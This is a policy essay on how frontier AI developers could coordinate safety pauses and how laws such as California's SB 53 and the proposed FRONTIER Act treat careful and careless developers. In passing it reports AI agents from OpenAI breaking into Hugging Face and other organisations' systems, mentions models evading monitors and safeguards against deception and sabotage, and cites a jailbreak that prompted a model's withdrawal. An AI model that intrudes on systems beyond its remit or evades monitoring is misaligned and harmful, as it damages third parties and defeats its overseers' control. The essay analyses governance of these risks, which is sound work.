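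The promise should name the rivals it depends on. Anthropic refers to "all competitors" near the threshold without saying who they are. If the group includes Chinese companies or every developer that publishes its weights, the matching clause may never apply. A condition that named five companies, with a procedure for adding a sixth that catches up, would be easier to satisfy.

Someone other than the companies should decide whether each has complied. A developer can report on itself where the question is simple, as Anthropic did in October 2024 when it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. But people can disagree about whether a safety argument is "strong", and a company that wants to release a model will tend to find its rivals' arguments weak. Outside evaluators could make these judgments instead. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio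 and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with similar access at several companies could confirm that every company had stopped, without revealing to any of them how the others train.

Finally, someone has to move first. If two developers each promise only to match the other's safeguards, both can keep their promises without doing anything. Moving first is less risky when the step is small and has an end date. For example, a developer could delay a release by four weeks and offer to extend the delay to twelve if four named rivals joined within that time, so that it would lose only those four weeks if they refused.

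Anthropic's six-week delay could serve as such a step, but it isn't a formal offer, and a rival that joined in would get nothing definite in return. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is due to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Anthropic could include terms for rivals in that framework.

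OpenAI's position has also shifted. In June, it argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, Altman was talking to employees about a pause coordinated with other labs.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November, OpenAI made a more concrete proposal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence"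 than surrender human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Its loss is about 2.08. If better training cuts the perplexity to 7, the loss falls to about 1.95. A shared limit might forbid any company to go below a set figure before the milestone, and require them all to use the same test text, divided into tokens in the same way.

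The measure is attractive because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, which a compute threshold does not, and because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made a small exchange of figures, which is how conditional cooperation is supposed to start. OpenAI published its own loss figures first. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return on 4 December, less than two weeks after the first reports of the proposal.

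Kaplan nevertheless thinks that a limit based on loss alone would fail because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. By the same reasoning, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

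Kaplan argues that a developer could also cheat, because changes to training can make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

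These objections are good. The other measures he wants, such as a model's ability to evade monitoring, would catch some of what loss misses, but they would make compliance with an agreement harder to judge. Anyone with the right access can check a loss figure, while experts can argue for months over whether a model is good at evading its monitors. In a workable agreement, a model that crossed a loss threshold might have to undergo the broader tests, run by outside evaluators, before the company could go further. To prevent cheating, the evaluators would have to see the training records as well as the result.

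The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a pace. OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that there should be one, but they would still have to persuade Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers to accept the same limits. If any of them refused, the two companies would again have to decide how long they could wait.

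### What competition law lets rivals agree

Agreements between rivals can also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A promise among five companies to postpone their best products could look like an agreement to limit output, even if all five sincerely feared those products.

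Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing to a specific safety test that each product must pass, since courts are generally more tolerant of genuine technical standards. An agreement simply to slow down would be much harder to defend.

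A developer can decide for itself to delay a model, as Anthropic did. Developers can usually share safety research, warn one another about attacks and develop common tests, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or launch plans. They can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. But they risk breaking competition law if they agree with one another not to build something or to delay its sale. Even an open offer of "we will wait if you do" carries some risk, because American enforcers have treated invitations to collude as unlawful when nobody accepted them.

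European law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm to competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions more thoroughly than the law required. An AI safety agreement should therefore set a minimum that any developer may exceed, because a pact to do no more than the minimum would be illegal and bad for safety.

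Encouragement from the White House does not by itself protect an agreement. The Defense Production Act provides a defence for some voluntary agreements that companies make under federal supervision, but the government would have to set one up and justify it on national defence grounds. Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements or, as Amodei has suggested, give a federal body the power to order a pause. A company that obeyed such an order would not have agreed anything with its rivals, and would not have to guess whether they would pause too.

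## Whether a common rule treats careful and careless developers alike

A common rule helps a careful developer only if its careless rivals have to do comparable work. Two companies under the same statute can still end up with very different burdens, so it is worth checking each design against four tests:

1. Developers that pose equal danger have equal duties.
2. A developer's duties do not grow because it promises or discloses more.
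3. A developer that already does the required work pays little extra.
4. Regulators can find and penalise a developer that does not do the work.

Regulating frontier AI developers can conflict with the aim of not penalising the careful ones. Regulators need information to find careless developers, but the companies that look hardest for problems in their own models usually have the most to report.

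### When the law enforces a company's own promises

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company largely decides what to promise in its framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow its own framework. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

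Suppose two developers with equally capable models each find a flaw in the filters that block help with weapons.

- **Company A** promised in its framework to repair such flaws within 14 days. It takes 21.
- **Company B** promised to repair them "in a timely manner". It takes five months.

Company A has the better record, but California could fine it because it exceeded the time limit in its framework by a week. Company B's flaw lasted about seven times as long, yet the company arguably kept its promise because it had set no specific limit.

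The fine would hardly matter to a leading developer. For Anthropic, $1 million was about eight minutes of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity could cost more, and it too would fall mainly on Company A. Its lawyers would probably advise it to copy Company B's wording. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a specific promise. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group, the Midas Project, said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards before release, Fortune (2026) reported. This was an accusation, not a finding by the state. But a developer that had never promised those safeguards could not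 have faced this accusation, however dangerous its model was.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. Still, SB 53 had made it riskier for a developer to leave a strict promise in its framework.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was meant to produce evidence for later policy, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, not to equalise safety work. Ziosi and colleagues also list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. Frameworks are public, so journalists and customers can compare a vague one with a better one. This puts some pressure on companies, but probably not enough to make one accept a legal risk that its rivals avoid.

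A better law would set a minimum for everyone and fine companies only for breaching it. If the minimum were 30 days, only Company B would be in breach. Company A could continue to promise 14 days, and the state would intervene only if the company misled the public about keeping that promise.

Duties to report risks can create a similar problem. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer's framework must cover internal use, but the developer can choose how thoroughly to assess the risks. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that without minimum requirements for assessments, such duties encourage companies to assess risks less rigorously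 or not at all. They propose letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that no company suffers for being the first to find a problem.

Illinois's compulsory audit will help less if auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework. Forty precise promises take longer to check than eight vague ones, so the careful company may even pay more for its audit.

### SB 53's first year

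Public evidence of compliance is thin. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. He said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

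Arnold and Llerena were less certain, because the clause on deception might apply. They thought the hardest thing to show would be that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They also objected to the clause, because officials often cannot know whether an incident shows increased risk until someone investigates it, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

Outsiders have therefore relied mostly on what OpenAI chose to reveal. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, it limited them to events over 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity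 incident notices* that OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been its contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the employees had broken its policies on sensitive information.

State officials turned to older laws. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in late September and sued it in November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards. Bonta also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

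The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. Four advocacy groups have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, as well as OpenAI, under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

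These cases show that general law can sometimes apply to a developer when a frontier law does not. But the investigations began after models had broken into other organisations' computers, and a court may take years to decide what OpenAI should have done.

Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI disclosed a great deal, including notices to 100 outside organisations by the end of September, and it faced subpoenas and a state lawsuit. However, Hugging Face had revealed the attack five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, and much of Bonta's complaint concerns information that OpenAI allegedly withheld. A developer whose models did the same thing without anyone noticing would have faced no subpoenas or lawsuit. OpenAI has since asked for a stronger state law, according to The Next Web's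 *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Federal minimums and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would deal with vague frameworks by having the new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists subjects the requirements must cover, such as risk thresholds, security and the response to incidents, but does not specify how demanding they must be. A strong regulation could require every developer to repair a dangerous flaw within 30 days, while a weak one could require only a procedure for repairs, which Company B would satisfy.

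The duties build up by tier:

| Developer | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A report on each new or substantially modified model it releases; reports of critical safety incidents | None required |
| Large | Also a safety framework, registration and regular summaries of risk from internal use | A yearly audit of whether it followed its framework |
| Very large | Also an assessment at least every six months | A licensed independent verifier judges whether its safeguards are adequate |

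A large developer's model may be as dangerous as a very large developer's. The large developer's auditor would check whether it kept its promises, but nobody outside government would have to judge whether those promises were good enough. The middle tier therefore depends heavily on how good the federal minimums are.

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. If the minimums set no deadline for repairs, Company A's seven days could cost it up to $7 million, while Company B would still owe nothing. Daily penalties are a poor way to enforce promises that a company could have left out, though they suit duties that every company shares.

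The fines are also small compared with what a developer might win by racing. In the first game-theory example, where the prize was worth $10 billion, a fine had to exceed $1.8 billion to make being careful the better choice whatever a rival did. A six-month violation at $1 million a day comes to about $180 million. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court to order compliance. A developer can't treat a court order as a business expense, as it can a fine.

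The extra cost for a careful developer should be modest. The leading companies already publish frameworks and reports on their models, so they would mainly pay for the audit and the verifier. A company that had done neither the testing nor the paperwork would have to pay for both.

### Who hires the verifier

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would need a licence and have to show it was independent of the AI industry. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have imposed reasonable security rules on METR and Redwood, but it could hardly have told them not to examine its safeguards.

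The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could defend itself by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems.

However, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. If a bad assessment delayed a release and cost $200 million, the developer would care far more about the result than about the fee, and the verifier would know that. Because the market would have only about five large customers, a verifier could lose a fifth or more of its business if one left. The government might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if the others had no spare staff. The bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent, which might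 expose the problem but would not remove it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who hires the inspector helps. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were much less likely to pass factories that broke the limits, and the factories then polluted less. AI safety is far harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would be less reliable. But the Commerce Department could easily assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

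*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, describes two laws that Newsom recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Newsom's proposed baseline standards would solve much of the problem with SB 53, because a company could no longer lower its legal duties by promising less. His plan would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

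### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could issue two kinds of emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

- A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to solve the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- A **final order** needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

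The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 180 days, which matches the fine in the game-theory example. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions, so a developer that has prepared loses less revenue. Suppose orders stop two models that each earn $10 million a day. One developer has already built most of the missing safeguard, finishes it in 20 days and loses $200 million. The other starts from nothing, takes 80 days and loses $800 million. The Secretary would have to replace the provisional order with a final one to stop the second model for that long.

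The Secretary would get fewer warnings about smaller developers, because only very large developers must have verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The solution is to give the government its own power to inspect smaller developers, rather than to make the verifiers less thorough.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. Hashim reports that the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counted as a safe model.

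Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under these rules to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. He is probably right. A careful company could hire a demanding evaluator while its rival hired an easy one, and both would meet the legal requirement. The careful company would still be at a competitive disadvantage, and customers would find it harder to tell the two apart.

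To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to present a detailed case to a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

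A court hears both sides and must give reasons, so a developer that officials dislike is safer there than in front of a cabinet secretary. Anthropic has good reason to value that protection after its disputes with the administration. Hashim quotes a harsher view from Mowshowitz, who said Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The FRONTIER Act is the better compromise because it lets the Secretary act first and then makes the Secretary defend the decision.

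Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Those provisions matter for treating equal dangers equally because they cover hazards that arise before any release.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Amodei then called for considerably more in his November essay. The October draft may no longer describe what Anthropic wants, but nobody can compare the two positions properly until the company puts the new one into legislative text.

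### The November bills

Without binding federal standards, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave Company B's vague promises largely unchanged. But California could still adopt Newsom's baseline and apply it to both companies.

The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies, comes closest to treating careful and careless developers alike. Company B could not avoid a finding by running light tests, because the evaluators would run the decisive ones, and neither company's public promises would affect the result.

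The bill's weak point is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, officials would have no common set of tests for deciding whether to block a model, and the companies that had studied their own models most closely would have the most evidence that officials could use against them.

Government testing could also become a bottleneck. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each model occupies a team of evaluators for six weeks. That makes 120 weeks of work a year, but two teams can do at most 104. The queue would delay every developer, including one that had already done excellent tests. Evaluators could reduce the delay by accepting a company's results after repeating a sample of them. Schiff's MONITOR Act would face the same problem, since every release of an advanced model would need approval.

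### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Lawmakers could also make certification voluntary and reward it with protection from lawsuits. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. Because it already meets the standard, certification costs it only a $5 million fee, so it joins and saves $5 million.

The scheme does not penalise candour and costs the careful developer nothing overall, but a careless developer stays out and keeps its liability. It expects to pay $50 million in damages, whereas qualifying would cost it $60 million in safety work plus the same fee.

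A weak standard makes things much worse because the protection is worth most to the company most likely to hurt someone. If the careless developer could qualify at a total cost of $8 million, it would save $42 million, more than eight times what the careful developer gained. A lax certificate would therefore subsidise the more dangerous developer at the expense of victims, who would lose their claims.

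Even a strict standard may not attract a poorly funded developer. The company in the earlier example that could expect to lose only $2 million a year would not pay a $5 million fee for protection. Certification can't replace compulsory duties, but it could supplement them, perhaps with a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut. The Illinois bill from February is weaker still, because a developer could get its protection without any certification.

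### Release decisions made case by case

The administration has meanwhile controlled some releases without a frontier law. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the sequence that followed:

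- On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

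The think tank opposes much of what this administration does, but a more conservative source, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), also describes the result as involuntary licensing in practice. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

Accounts of the June action differ in emphasis. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 rather than a general withdrawal, but both descriptions could be right. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to block all users.

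The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export rules a "strained fit" for restricting models, partly because the department had rescinded a rule in 2025 that would have created a category for model weights. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. The courts can protect a company only if it is willing to sue the government that decides on its next release.

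The action was also selective. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, without formal tests or an agreed threshold. A rival's model might have had the same weakness and stayed on sale because nobody had reported it. Even if the officials were right about Fable, acting this way does not impose equal duties for equal danger.

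It is harder to tell whether discretion falls hardest on the developers that disclose most. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and OpenAI had shown the government its plans and its model's capabilities before launching GPT-5.6. Both companies then faced restrictions. But their models were also among the most capable available, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Two cases can't show which of these factors explains the restrictions, especially without an equally capable developer that kept quiet for comparison. Discretion still creates a bad incentive. When companies don't know the criteria, anything they reveal might count against them, so the safest policy is to reveal less.

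Officials may sometimes have to act before Congress does. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. The FRONTIER Act would do much of this and make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid that limit by citing another ground, such as ordinary national security.

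### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. A federal ceiling stops states from adding their own duties on the same subject.

A ceiling gives every developer the same duties, but how evenly it treats them in practice depends on how strict the federal duties are. Suppose a careful developer spends $100 million a year on safety, its rival spends nothing, and federal law then requires $20 million of safety work a year. The gap falls to $80 million. If a state could raise the requirement to $70 million, the gap would fall to $30 million. A ceiling would prevent that, so a weak federal standard could protect the careless developer's cost advantage.

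A floor can leave developers paying for duplicate audits. If three states each require their own $3 million audit, a careful developer pays $9 million to prove the same facts three times. States can avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's audits or equivalent federal ones. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The case for national control is stronger for secret evaluations and foreign threats. Arnold and Llerena, who want better state reporting laws, agree that states often lack the expertise and resources for national security questions.

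A clause in the original FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting stricter rules than the Act's own on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would probably also block the independent testing in Newsom's plan. It might not block his proposed shutdown power or his cap on recursive self-improvement, because neither fits neatly into the three subjects.

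Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft goes further and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model. The clause could affect cases like Bonta's against OpenAI, in which he is asking a state court for an injunction. A lawsuit for nuisance or unfair competition would have a much better chance under the FRONTIER Act, because it preserves generally applicable laws.

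A ceiling can also leave a period with no effective rule. Large developers would have at least a year after the FRONTIER Act became law to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would also need assessments, but not until at least a year after the government first licensed a verifier with room for new clients. If that licence came nine months after enactment, assessments might not begin until month 21. Unless Congress delayed preemption to match, state duties could end long before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in place until an equivalent federal duty was in force, and by letting states act again if the federal standard went several years without an update.

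## Whether frontier rules protect large incumbents

A common rule can treat careful and careless developers alike and still favour large companies over small ones. Critics often call this regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The economist George Stigler, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), wrote that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit.

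### Motive, effect and dilution

Some critics argue that large developers ask for rules to burden their rivals. Internal emails would be the best evidence of that motive. Without them, outsiders can look at the specific provisions a company asks for. A developer that wanted to hurt start-ups would have little reason to support exempting them.

Others who say that frontier rules protect incumbents mean that the rules entrench large developers, regardless of intent. To test this, researchers could compare investment, market shares and the number of new companies before and after a law, or compare companies just above and just below its threshold. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short for a good test.

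A third accusation is that developers weaken the rules they publicly support. The evidence would be successive drafts of a bill and records of who asked for each change.

The first and third accusations are hard to reconcile. A law that a company has made ineffective is not much of a barrier to its rivals, unless it is ineffective only for that company. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, of whom 15 described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts' main worry was that capture would produce weak or lopsided regulation, or none at all. That worry is closer to a concern about diluted rules than to the investors' complaint that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep others out.

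### Fixed and proportional costs

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for smaller developers. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year for lawyers, documents and an audit, a company that spends $100 million a year would lose 5% of its budget, while one that spends $10 billion would lose 0.05%. If the law instead cost each company 1% of its spending, the two would pay $1 million and $100 million, and neither would gain an advantage over the other.

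An exemption reverses the usual effect. The table assumes that the law exempts companies spending less than $1 billion a year.

| Annual spending | $5 million fixed cost | Cost of 1% | $5 million with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 1% | 0.05% |

The exemption gives the smallest company a slight advantage over the other two. The heaviest burden now falls on the company that has just reached $1 billion, which is probably best placed to challenge the largest.

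Compliance costs have a large fixed component. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, priced the toughest version of the EU's duties for general-purpose models then under negotiation in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation, and technical documentation. Compliance came to about €820,000, or 1.34%, for a model that cost €61 million to build, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for one that cost €2 billion. The larger model cost about 33 times as much to build, but less than twice as much to bring into compliance.

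The Future Society called these costs negligible, and they are negligible compared with the price of the chips, but they weigh about 19 times as heavily on the smaller model. The estimate also assumes that developers already do most of the testing, so a company that had skipped it would pay much more. That extra cost is harder to object to, since the rule exists to make such companies do the testing.

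Rinehart (2025), a critic of regulation, reached a similarly small figure in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He had several language models read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $843,000, less than 1% of the budget of a company that spends $100 million. Rinehart rightly treated the wide range as a sign of uncertainty. The version he tested also required regular outside audits, which New York later dropped, so his figures may be high for the amended act and for SB 53, which the amended act resembles.

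Estimates for the EU are much larger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites upper figures of €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance with the AI Act, or 17% on top of development costs. At 17%, a company spending $100 million on development would pay another $17 million. However, these figures cover AI systems in general, including small high-risk products, and a fixed cost that adds 17% to the cost of developing a cheap hiring tool can be negligible for a frontier model.

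Waiting for approval costs developers more than the paperwork does. *Certified Safe* (2024), which considers rules requiring approval before release, notes that several analysts warn such rules could concentrate development among large organisations. A start-up with one product that spends $100 million a year would use up $25 million during a three-month wait, before it could sell anything. A large developer facing the same wait would still earn money from its older models.

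Start-ups that build on another developer's model may pay a little more for it, as the advocacy group Engine fears. If a developer with $10 billion in sales passed the whole $5 million on to its customers, its prices would rise by 0.05%, and a start-up that buys $1 million of access a year would pay $500 more.

### What happened with data protection and banking

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018,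 though it persisted in advertising.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found a larger effect on apps, estimating that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's Play store to leave and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Many apps cost very little to make, so even a modest legal bill can be a reason to withdraw one. A developer that has just spent $100 million on training has less reason to withdraw its model over a bill that size. The GDPR is good evidence of what a rule without a size exemption can do. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) mentions that some analysts suspect Google wanted the same advantage in AI.

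American banking is a closer comparison because its rules get stricter as banks grow. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that banks just below these thresholds slowed their growth. Economists have also long observed an unusual number of companies with 49 employees in France, where several labour rules begin at 50.

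Exemptions can protect small companies while discouraging medium-sized ones from growing. Lawmakers can also change the thresholds. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for closer supervision of banks from $50 billion to $250 billion for most purposes, which relieved medium-sized banks but also freed some quite large ones.

### Who has lobbied for what

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others urged the EU to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the companies that provide them. Many of those businesses are much smaller than the providers, so this is some of the better evidence that large AI companies want rules that burden their rivals, though they may only have wanted to avoid the burden themselves.

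Anthropic's record in California fits dilution better. In August 2024, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the revised SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had helped influence the revisions, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei later said that the bill's precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly outdated, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He may well have been right, but he was also asking for fewer binding tests on his own company.

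Anthropic then supported SB 53, alongside labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. These changes weakened the bill, but they are poor evidence against its supporters because so many opponents were pressing for amendments.

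In August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom urging him not to pass rules that might drive start-ups out of California. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, called the letter misleading. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, so OpenAI had far more at stake than the start-ups did. OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law.

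The AI Alliance, an open-source AI group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, argued that the unamended RAISE Act would have a chilling effect on open models and on the researchers and start-ups that use them.

The best-known accusation came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to the company's co-founder Jack Clark, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a state "regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. A week later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a statement defending the company's work with the government. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with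 Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic also repeated its preference for a national standard.

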